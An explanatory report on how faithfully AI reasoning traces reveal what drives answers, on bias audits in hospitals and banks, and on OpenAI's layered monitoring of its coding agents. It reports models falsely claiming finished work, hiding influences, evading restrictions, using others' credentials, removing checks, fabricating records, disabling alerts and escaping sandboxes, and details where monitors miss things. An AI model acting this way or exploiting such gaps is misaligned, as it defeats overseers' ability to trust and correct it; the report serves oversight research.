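OpenAI concluded that most of the reasoning models it tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read only the trace did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Scores were very low in a test of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), in which people asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. Reading traces may therefore be a poor way to detect the kind of deference that GPT-4o and other models showed to doctors' opinions.

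Monitoring was also weak in tasks with missing information or broken tools, where some models falsely claimed to have finished the work and their traces showed no sign of the lie. This fits the argument from necessity, because such a lie takes almost no reasoning. In the other outcome-property tests, Guan and colleagues found no clear case of a monitor missing misbehaviour, once they allowed for doubtful labels.

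All the monitors in this comparison were OpenAI models, which may interpret the traces of other OpenAI models more easily. The only DeepSeek model tested was a small one with 8 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the full R1 that some hospitals run.

Other researchers have since adopted the method. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applied six of the evaluations to 12 models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the score to compare a new model with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size. The tests need many runs of each model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that takes less compute, in which an ordinary language model rates how readable and complete a trace is.

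### Trace length, reinforcement learning and model size

Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found monitorability quite high at medium and high reasoning settings, and generally low when the trace was short or missing. Developers and API customers can often choose how much reasoning a model does, so they can act on this finding.

Asking the model about its behaviour afterwards also helped the monitor. The researchers asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and let the monitor read the trace that the model wrote before replying. The reply alone helped less, and it is all a hospital gets when it questions a closed model about its advice.

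Reinforcement learning could weaken monitorability by encouraging shorter or stranger traces. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability scores through the training of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, a coding model. Both models' scores rose early and then mostly held steady, although those of GPT-5.1 Codex Max dipped markedly midway. The changes largely followed trace length. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) has since tracked the same score through the training of two other models.

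Guan and colleagues acknowledge that two training runs are too few to rule out harm from larger runs, and a decline later appeared in GPT-6 Astra.

To check that the tests could detect a decline, the team trained models to write uninformative traces. One model's scores fell sharply. Its traces became shorter, and some were just single filler words such as "Weasel". Another model was penalised only for mentioning three specific topics, and its score fell on just one of the 13 evaluations, so a developer that ran a narrower set of tests could easily have missed the decline.

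Model size matters for monitoring because a larger model does more computation for each token and may need to write out less of its reasoning. OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training varied about a hundredfold in computing power, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. It compared them at equal ability on mathematics, science and coding problems. In general, a smaller model that reasoned more could nearly match a larger one that reasoned little, and was considerably easier to monitor.

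OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models did not fit the pattern, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The smaller model also needs more total computation and may take longer to answer. For a closed model, the customer would pay for the extra tokens, but only the developer could read them.

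## Do models disclose what changed their answers?

A hospital that runs R1 can read its full traces, but they may leave out what decided the answer. When Anthropic planted hints in exam questions in 2025, R1's traces mentioned only 39% of the hints that changed its answers. A larger study a year later found 75%. Both figures can be right, because the result depends on how openly researchers word the hint and what they count as a mention. At either rate, a doctor can't conclude that a patient's sex didn't affect the answer just because the trace doesn't mention it.

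### How the hint test works

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer. Then she asks again, adding a hint that points to a different, wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours B. If the answer changes to B, she checks whether the reasoning trace mentions the professor. She excludes questions where the answer stays the same, because the hint had no visible effect to disclose.

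Suppose she does this with 200 questions, each with four options. The model's answer stays the same on 140, changes to the hinted option on 50, and changes to another option on 10. The trace mentions the hint in 18 of those 50 cases, a disclosure rate of 36%.

Some of those 50 answers would have moved anyway, since any change to a prompt can change a close decision. Another 10 answers moved to options that were neither the model's first answer nor the hinted one. Each question has two such options, so about 5 answers moved to each by chance, and probably about 5 moved to the hinted option by chance too. The hint therefore caused about 45 of the 50 moves. If traces mention the hint only when it mattered, the corrected rate is 18/45, or 40%. OpenAI's monitorability score includes a similar adjustment.

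The strength of this test is that the researcher knows what changed the answer because she added it herself, whereas in ordinary use nobody knows.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used questions from MMLU (general academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which later ran a similar test on other models, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed trace is not a sign that the model has disclosed what changed its answer.

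There were six kinds of hint:

- an expert's opinion
- a claim that the model had chosen that option before
- a visual pattern in the options
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- the answer that an automatic grader expects
- an answer taken from a stolen key

In Anthropic's tests, reinforcement learning that rewarded results raised disclosure a little, and then the gains levelled off. When training rewarded models for following wrong hints, they used the hints more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

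OpenAI's coding agent, by contrast, wrote openly about its plans to cheat until the developers penalised it. The difference probably comes from the task. Skipping software tests takes some planning, which an agent tends to write down, while choosing option B because a hint points to it takes almost none. Many decisions in hospitals and banks are more like choosing option B, with a short answer and a record full of possible influences.

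### Twelve open-weight models

Young put 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, making 41,832 runs. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases across the five kinds of written hint, about a third of the runs with a written hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace relied on the hint as a reason for the answer.

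By this standard, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest (89.9%). R1's rate was 74.8%, leaving about 300 cases where a hint changed the answer and the judge found no disclosure. Model size explained very little of the variation. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model disclosed hints more often than the older one, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

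Disclosure rates varied widely with the kind of hint. The table also gives rates from a more lenient method, which counts a trace as disclosing the hint if a word search finds a reference to it. If the search finds none, a panel of three models classifies the trace.

| Hint | Cases where it changed the answer | Disclosed, strict judge | Disclosed, lenient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
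| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Under the strict judge, models were more likely to disclose that they had cheated than that they had deferred to someone's opinion. Young suggests that their training taught them to flag ethical violations. Hospitals have more need for models to disclose deference, because a patient's record nearly always contains another doctor's opinion and rarely contains an illicit answer. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If R1 treats a colleague's correct diagnosis the same way, it will adopt the diagnosis without saying so and appear to have confirmed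 it.

Young did not subtract moves that would have happened by chance, but the sixth hint gives a rough idea of how many there were. It placed the wrong option first in the list without adding any words, and only 3% of answers moved to that option. Subtracting 3 points would change little for most hints. But the claim about an earlier choice moved only 11% of answers, so more than a quarter of those moves could be due to chance, and the true disclosure rate for that hint could be nearer 50% than 36%.

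Models disclosed the hint much less often in their final answers than in their traces. In a simple keyword search, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of answers. For gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the figures were 93% and 0%. R1 had one of the smallest gaps, with 95.5% and 72.5%.

Young describes this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select one option, so the answer was short and included little else. The keyword search also counts traces that only repeat the question, including the hint. Even so, someone who sees only the answer, as many users of closed models do, is far less likely to learn about the hint's influence.

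### Why R1 scored 39% and 75%

Young worded the hints more explicitly than Anthropic did. In the grader hint, for example, Anthropic used Python code, while Young stated in plain English which answer the grader expected. An obvious hint is easier for a model to mention. Young also accessed R1 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and that version may have differed from the one Anthropic tested.

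The judges also applied different criteria. To test how much this matters, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces. The disclosure rate was 74.4% with the word search alone, 82.6% with the word search and the panel, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. R1's rates were 92%, 95% and 75%, in the same order.

The methods disagreed most about the professor hint. In 883 of the 2,034 cases, the lenient method counted the trace as disclosing the hint and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. The reverse happened in two cases. Suppose a trace contains a note that a professor favours B, a statement that the model will work the problem out anyway, and then an argument for B. A word search counts that as disclosure, but a strict judge may not, because the trace presents the argument as the reason for the answer.

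Even the ranking of the models depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the lenient method and seventh under the strict one. These results contradict the claim in *Lie to Me* that the rankings are stable. Young had no human labels for the traces, so the data cannot show which method is right.

A hospital choosing between two models therefore can't compare disclosure rates from separate studies. It would need to test both with the same judge and the same hints, preferably ones that resemble its own records.

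### Can a hint act without appearing in the trace?

Under the hint test, a trace is unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the trace doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such a trace may only be incomplete. Many influences shape a model's computation at once, and a few paragraphs of text can't include them all. The steps the trace does include may still have helped produce the answer.

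Researchers took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the model must have been using the trace. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for one combination of model and hint. The researchers also generated many traces for the same question. With the professor hint, the small model Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint in at least one of 16 attempts about 90% of the time, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata.

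Their most informative experiment separates two ways a hint can affect an answer. Suppose a model gives the hinted option a 10% probability when it has the plain question and the trace it wrote for that question.

- **Direct effect:** The researcher adds the hint to the question but keeps the old trace. The probability rises to 25%, so the hint adds 15 points without going through the trace.
- **Indirect effect:** She removes the hint from the question but inserts the trace that the model wrote when it had seen the hint. The probability rises to 30%, so the hint adds 20 points through the trace.

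In all three small models, Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint affected the answer indirectly, by changing the reasoning steps, even though the traces did not mention the professor.

Their evidence has weaknesses. Most of the models were small and were not reasoning models, although some results held for the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. The judge they used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31% of them. They repeated two of their checks on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held.

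A model's failure to mention a hint doesn't make the whole trace a rationalisation, but this is little help to an auditor. If a colleague's remark tilts each step of a model's argument towards one drug, the argument can be a genuine part of the computation and still not show the remark's influence, which is what the auditor wants to know about. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes the possibility of a subtle bias that builds up over the course of the trace, mostly without being mentioned.

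### Other ways to measure faithfulness

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the hint test, but these often perform poorly too. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) scores automatic measures by their agreement with reference labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On a set of logic questions, the best result came from inserting mistakes into the trace, as Li and colleagues did with the music assistant. This method scored 0.30 for GPT-4o but only 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing steps from the trace scored below zero for three of the four models.

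*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) concludes that such measures fail on questions the model gets wrong, which a hospital most needs to catch. It also finds that one benchmark's documentation swapped the meanings of its labels, so anyone who relied on the documentation would have confused right answers with wrong ones.

A more practical measure is whether the trace helps someone predict the model's next decision. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave other models one case and the reasoning model's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a similar case, first without the trace and then with it. The score is the share of prediction error that the trace removes. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for instance, error falls from 30% to 20%, and the score is 33%. Three small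 reasoning models scored between 30% and 38%.

The team then trained the models to write shorter traces. One model, Olmo3-7B, predicted diabetes from patients' records. Before this training, it answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, it also answered yes about half the time for patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of the time for those with normal levels. Its traces still described raised glucose as the main risk factor, and the score on this task fell from 77% to 12%.

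A doctor who read only the traces would have had little reason to suspect a change, and hint tests might have missed it too. Lewis-Lim et al. added misleading remarks to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong option. The shortened traces generally revealed the influence of these remarks about as often as the full traces did, except after very heavy shortening.

### Hints in medicine and lending

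*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, with and without hints. Without hints, the models answered between 86% and 92% correctly. When given a hint stating that a wrong option was correct, they chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

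These were the explanations shown to the user, so the hidden traces may have disclosed more. The hint was also blunt, and a model could reasonably treat "the correct answer is option B" as information from the examiner. But a patient or doctor reading the explanation would have seen a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign that the answer came from a hint.

Planted hints are artificial, but a loan application already contains many details that could influence a model in the same way. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for details that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. A language model first suggests details that might matter, such as an applicant's sex or religion. It then writes two versions of each application that differ only in that detail, and the model under test decides on both. The method reports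 a hidden influence if the decisions favour one version more often than chance would explain and the written reasoning cites the detail in at most 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

In 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, its stated reason for rejecting one application was the applicant's debts. It approved the other, which had the same debts, on the ground that good credit outweighed them. Either explanation would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only one of them.

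Five of the seven models favoured women by about two to three points. One of the five was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that had as many hidden influences as a similar model without reasoning training. Effects of this size are small for any one applicant but add up over thousands of loans. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended detail, and that an unmentioned influence isn't necessarily unfair.

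Some traces do disclose such influences. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* examined the race and sex that models assigned to patients with particular diseases. R1 misrepresented the racial distribution for 89% of the conditions. Its traces included explicit remarks that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but cited no figures.

### Changing the input

A deployer who wants to know whether a patient's sex affects a model's advice can change the sex in the record and run the case again. This works with closed models because it needs only their decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan used the same idea in a 2004 study, in which they sent employers invented CVs under different names. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) followed that study and built 1,500 pairs of applications with racially associated names to test mortgage decisions.

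In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether models' triage ratings change with a patient's sex and first name. They made 9,346 pairs of cases that differed in these details, using emergency records from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital where Brodeur and colleagues tested o1. Five models rated the urgency of each case on a five-point scale. The rating changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

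A model may also change its answer when the input stays the same, so a tester has to run some identical cases twice. Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating in 11.7% of the swapped pairs but in only 0.4% of identical repeats, so the swap clearly mattered. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) instead switches off the randomness in the models' output. It also adds one detail at a time to show which detail caused a change.

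The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Nemotron-3-Super's ratings were the least stable, but they disadvantaged the man only slightly more often than the woman. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. When its ratings were compared with later hospital admissions, there was almost no difference between the sexes, so a hospital that checked only that comparison would have missed the disparity.

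When Young and Matthews told the models to reason step by step in writing, four of the five changed their ratings more often after the swap, and all five agreed less with the ratings in the hospital's records.

Removing the patient's name, age and sex worked better. Gemini-3-Flash's ratings then changed in only 0.5% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 no longer favoured either sex. But when the researchers put age back, DeepSeek-V3.1 again gave women the less urgent rating more often, by about 1.25 to 1. Doctors need to know a patient's age, so a hospital can't delete every detail that might cause bias.

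Some systems pass tests for bias by race and sex. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool that helps courts check debt cases in which the defendant never responded. The researchers ran 155 cases eight times each, with names associated with different races and sexes, and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The tool answers narrow factual questions and cites passages from the file, which probably makes bias less likely than if it made open-ended judgments. The researchers have not yet tested other details, such as addresses.

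A bank could test whether an applicant's address affects a model's answer by changing the postcode and keeping income, debts and credit history the same. It should decide beforehand which effects would be acceptable, since a postcode may legitimately affect the model's estimate of a mortgaged house's value but not its assessment of the applicant's repayment record. It should also test the decision that affects people. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit using dental X-rays, found that demographic details changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's diagnosis in 14.1% of comparisons but its treatment plan in only 2.0%. GPT-5.4 changed the diagnosis less often (7.4%) and the treatment plan more often (9.0%).

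The test needs many cases. The statistics for Claude Sonnet 4 and religion imply, very roughly, that the two decisions differed in 350 of the 2,500 pairs, with about 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 favouring the other version. A bank that tested only 200 pairs would expect a split of about 18 to 10, which could easily be due to chance. For the same reason, one changed decision proves little about an individual applicant. If she complains, or has a legal right to an explanation, the bank can run her application many times with each postcode and compare the approval rates.

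Changing the inputs can reveal only the influences that somebody thinks to test. Traces help identify what to test, even if they disclose only some of those influences. If R1's traces often mention that a disease is common in a certain group, the hospital knows to start by changing whether the patient belongs to that group.

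## How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

A bank can test a model by running the same loan application twice, because nothing happens until the bank acts on the answer. But a coding agent takes actions while it works, sometimes for hours, so a bad step can cause damage before anyone reads the reasoning trace.

OpenAI uses other models to monitor the coding agents its employees use inside the company. It described its monitoring system on 19 March 2026 and a much larger version on 29 October. The March system read each session after it had ended. The October system checks agents while they are still working, and for the most sensitive work it also compares their transcripts with network records.

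### What a coding agent can reach

An agent with an employee's passwords and digital keys, known as credentials, can do almost anything the employee can, and much faster. It can delete a database or release faulty software to customers. Some of that damage is permanent, so this is a high-stakes use even though no patient or defendant is involved.

Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, points out that OpenAI's agents can inspect the documentation and code behind the safeguards meant to restrain them and, in some cases, try to alter those safeguards. Employees can also give a model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's safety statement of 18 November.

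OpenAI uses auditor agents to look for abuse of this access. They vary a task and adapt their approach to draw out misbehaviour. In December OpenAI reported that the audits had caught models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Because the audits seek out misbehaviour, they can't be used to estimate how common it is in ordinary work. Misbehaviour also happens outside tests. By May 2026, the database of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, contained 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*.

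Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for such tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways its earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and, before restoring it, added monitoring of trajectories, the full sequences of an agent's steps. A monitor that judges each step separately can miss harm that results from a series of steps that each look harmless.

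### The March system

The March monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, itself a reasoning model. It received the full conversation from each session: the instructions, the agent's messages and reasoning trace, the commands the agent sent to its tools, and what the tools returned. It checked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules. It categorised suspicious cases, rated their severity, and alerted the people responsible within 30 minutes of the end of the session.

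Over five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model works towards a hidden aim. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, and OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams reviewed them. Many of those came from employees who were provoking the agents to test them. If the total was 20 million sessions, ordinary work set off a moderate alert in fewer than one in 20,000.

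OpenAI found that its agents could be too willing to work around a restriction to finish a job, especially when the wording of the request encouraged it. In one case, after a system denied it access, an agent tried several times to evade the restriction before settling on an approach that complied. OpenAI's own instructions to the agent had encouraged this. After the company rewrote them, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. OpenAI found no evidence that agents had aims beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

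The monitor also flagged every session that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a monitor probably catches the same obvious cases that employees do. The evidence is also weaker if there were few reports. Even if the reports were a random sample of all problems, a monitor that caught 20 out of 20 could still be missing as many as 14% of problems.

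OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in ordinary traffic. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI said this test was easier than real work in several ways.

OpenAI says its monitor covered more than 99.9% of activity. The rest ran mainly in custom or local set-ups. If the figure refers to sessions, as many as 20,000 of the 20 million went unmonitored, far more than the 1,000 that produced moderate alerts, and employees with unusual set-ups may well be doing unusual work. The figure also seems to describe only internal coding. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology outlet, reports that July's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in security evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors.

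### The October system

OpenAI extended its monitoring after the breach. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model has tools. It also monitors all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the system into four layers, numbered from 0. The early layers handle a lot of traffic with little computing power, while later layers receive fewer cases and use more computing power on each.

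| Layer | What enters | What it examines | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Monitored traffic, except frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex | The model's internal numerical state | Everything flagged, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1. Model reviewer | Cases from Layer 0 and all traffic that skips it | Recent conversation, trace and tool use | Suspicious cases |
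| 2. Investigating agent | Cases the reviewer flagged | The agent's full history; it can also run code | Reports, and alerts for work that skips Layer 3 |
| 3. Automated investigation | Cases from sensitive work, including Codex | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents | Alerts to people |

As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. With activations of 0.8 and 0.3 and weights of 2 and −1, the total is 1.3, so a threshold of 1 would produce a flag. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on examples they have labelled harmless or concerning. The model computes the activations anyway, so the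 probe adds very little computation.

OpenAI sets its probes to catch as many problems as possible and accepts more false alarms as a result. This is sensible for a first layer, because later layers can filter out false alarms but probably won't receive the cases that the probes miss.

In principle, a probe can detect something the trace leaves out, which becomes more valuable as some newer models' traces reveal less. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal during reward hacking and probes that detect it efficiently and in real time. Goodfire sells tools for analysing models' internals, so independent replication would make the claim more convincing.

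Probes give no reason for a flag, so something else has to work out what happened. They also learn from labelled examples, so they may miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has labelled. OpenAI is still testing whether its probes can detect unfamiliar kinds, so it also forwards a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.

Internal Codex traffic and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which train the most capable models, skip the probes and go straight to the model reviewer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag too much of this traffic to be a useful filter. A language model therefore reads all of the internal Codex traffic, which costs more but doesn't depend on what the probes learned.

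The reviewer receives the agent's recent conversation, with the same context the agent had when it acted, and checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For Codex and frontier training, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more text. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes, so that a turn lasting several hours is checked before it ends.

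If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. Suppose the reviewer flags an agent for trying to break into a server during an evaluation. The investigator can read the agent's whole history, look up the evaluation's purpose, and find that breaking in was the assigned task. It can also write and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence.

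OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and for alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). The security investigator looks for incidents where someone may need to intervene, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger, and reviewers compare its reports to find recurring patterns.

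A final layer of monitoring, used for Codex, evaluations and reinforcement learning, compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation. If an agent's trace describes fetching a file from an internal server but the network log shows a connection to an outside address, the mismatch reveals a problem that a reader of the trace alone would miss. The comparison can also clear an agent that wrote about sending data outside but never did. The log is useful evidence because an agent without access to it can't change it by writing a misleading account of a connection.

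### From an alert to a person

When paging is on, a high-priority alert typically reaches OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert. Some critical alerts also pause the affected work automatically. Responders can then examine the evidence and affected systems, and contain the incident.

False alarms limit how widely OpenAI can use paging. According to Diario TI, only frontier training can trigger a page at any hour. Other traffic can page people only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic. A model reads everything that OpenAI's coding agents do, but a dangerous action would not page anyone. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

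The best evidence that the system can work comes from a training run, where paging was available. On 20 September 2026, a model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. This was well within the 30-minute target for alerts that OpenAI had announced in August, according to Mint's *When AI goes rogue*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The breach happened on a Sunday, so paging limited to working hours might have left the alert unread until Monday.

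OpenAI also replayed the record of July's breach with the new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had expanded the system in response to that incident, so this is a weaker test than detecting an incident the designers had never seen.

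The usefulness of even a quick alert depends on how people respond to it. On 27 June, a security tool warned OpenAI about suspicious activity by its agents, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Customers get a more limited version of this monitoring. It covers tool use by models that cross the critical cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. The monitor can pause a conversation, and a business can have alerts sent to its own security team, but cases do not routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers. It covers requests with tools made through OpenAI's Responses API but not through another interface, Chat Completions. The monitor may also have less context when OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data. A bank that runs one of these agents therefore has to check which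 interface its software uses and have someone ready to respond to alerts.

### A million hypothetical sessions

A hypothetical example shows why OpenAI uses several layers of monitoring and still has trouble with false alarms. Suppose agents complete a million sessions, 100 of which contain a real problem. If the first monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate (the share of harmless sessions it flags), it catches 90 of the 100 problems but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions.

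A second monitor then examines every flagged session. It keeps 90% of the real problems and 1% of the false alarms.

| | Real problems | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second monitor | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

If a person needs 10 minutes to check an alert, the first monitor alone would create about 1,680 hours of work, or 42 weeks for one full-time reviewer. Adding the second monitor would cut this to about 30 hours, but it would miss nine real problems that the first monitor had caught. A third monitor with the same rates would remove nearly all of the remaining false alarms but miss another eight real problems, which makes it a bad choice if each of them could be a disaster.

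The calculation probably overstates how many false alarms the second monitor would remove, because any monitor that reads the same text may flag the same harmless sessions as the first. If the second monitor kept 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, people would receive about 1,000 of them along with the 81 real problems. Network records are a different kind of evidence, so a check against them is less likely to repeat an error caused by the wording of a trace.

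If problems were 100 times as common, nearly half of the first monitor's flags would be correct without a second stage. OpenAI hasn't published the rates outsiders would need to do this calculation for its real system.

### What a random sample can find

In the example, the first monitor misses 10 problems among the 989,911 sessions it does not flag. Checking a random 5% of those would mean reading about 49,500 more sessions, nearly five times as many as the monitor flagged. The sample would contain 0.5 missed problems on average, and there is a 60% chance that it would contain none.

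The sample is more useful for finding a common kind of misbehaviour that the probes miss. Suppose agents start misbehaving in a new way in 2,000 sessions and the probes miss every one. The sample would contain about 100 of those sessions, and the model reviewer would probably catch enough of them for the team to see that the probes needed retraining.

The team can also use a sample to estimate how many problems the probes miss. If a reviewer who reliably recognises problems found none in the 49,500 sampled sessions, the team could be 95% confident that the probes had missed no more than about 60. That would be reassuring if the team was worried about thousands of missed problems, but if there were only 100 to begin with, the probes could have missed more than half of them.

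OpenAI's 5% sample can't measure how well the monitoring system performs on Codex traffic, which never passes through the probes. To measure that, people or a stronger monitor would have to reread sessions that the model reviewer had cleared. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its methods for evaluating the system, and the miss rate from those audits would be one of the most useful numbers it could publish.

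### Checking before or after an action

Both of OpenAI's systems mostly review an agent's actions after it has taken them. The company said in March that faster checks could eventually allow the monitor to examine actions beforehand. Deciding when to check means weighing delay and cost against how much harm the check can prevent.

| When the monitor checks | Delay to the agent | Cost | Harm it can prevent |
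|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | The agent waits for approval | A check for each action, and false alarms that block legitimate work | The action itself |
| During the session | None | Several readings of a long session | Later actions, if someone stops the agent in time |
| After the session | None | One reading | Further damage and similar incidents in later sessions |

If an agent takes 300 actions in a session and a monitor needs four seconds to approve each one, the checks add 20 minutes. If the monitor also blocks 1% of harmless actions, it will interrupt the agent three times in an average session, and only about one session in 20 will be uninterrupted. With delays and interruptions like these, employees would soon look for a way to switch the monitor off.

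Checks during the session avoid this problem but can come too late. If checks run every 30 minutes and an alert takes up to 15 more minutes to reach someone, an agent could keep working for about 45 minutes after its first bad action, or 270 actions at one every 10 seconds. The alert may still come soon enough to stop an agent that is gradually exploring a network, but an agent can copy a password or delete a backup in one action.

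A sensible compromise is to check in advance only the actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data, changing permissions or sending files outside the company. If 10 of the 300 actions are of this kind, the checks add 40 seconds and wrongly interrupt about one session in 10. The monitor still has to read everything else afterwards, because an agent can cause harm through a series of actions that were not checked in advance.

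Asking the user for permission is another way to check actions in advance, but it fails if the user approves everything. In September 2026 Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer the reviewer's pickup address. The reviewer had expected Muse to ask him about offers, but later realised he had set its permission to "Always", Mint reports.

When a monitor flags a sample from a reinforcement learning run, OpenAI keeps the sample in the training and leaves its reward unchanged, because penalising the trace could teach the model to hide its plans, as happened in the experiment by Baker and colleagues. The monitoring is asynchronous, so training does not have to wait for each investigation.

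Some indirect pressure may remain, because OpenAI also tracks the number of flags during training and uses that number to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Changing a run until the flags disappeared could favour misbehaviour that the monitors don't recognise.

### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

In its December post, OpenAI mentions that an agent disabled security alerts during ordinary work. An agent can do this without planning to escape oversight, if the monitor seems to be in the way of its task and its credentials allow it to change the settings. Monitoring that runs inside the agent's own program works only as long as the agent doesn't tamper with it.

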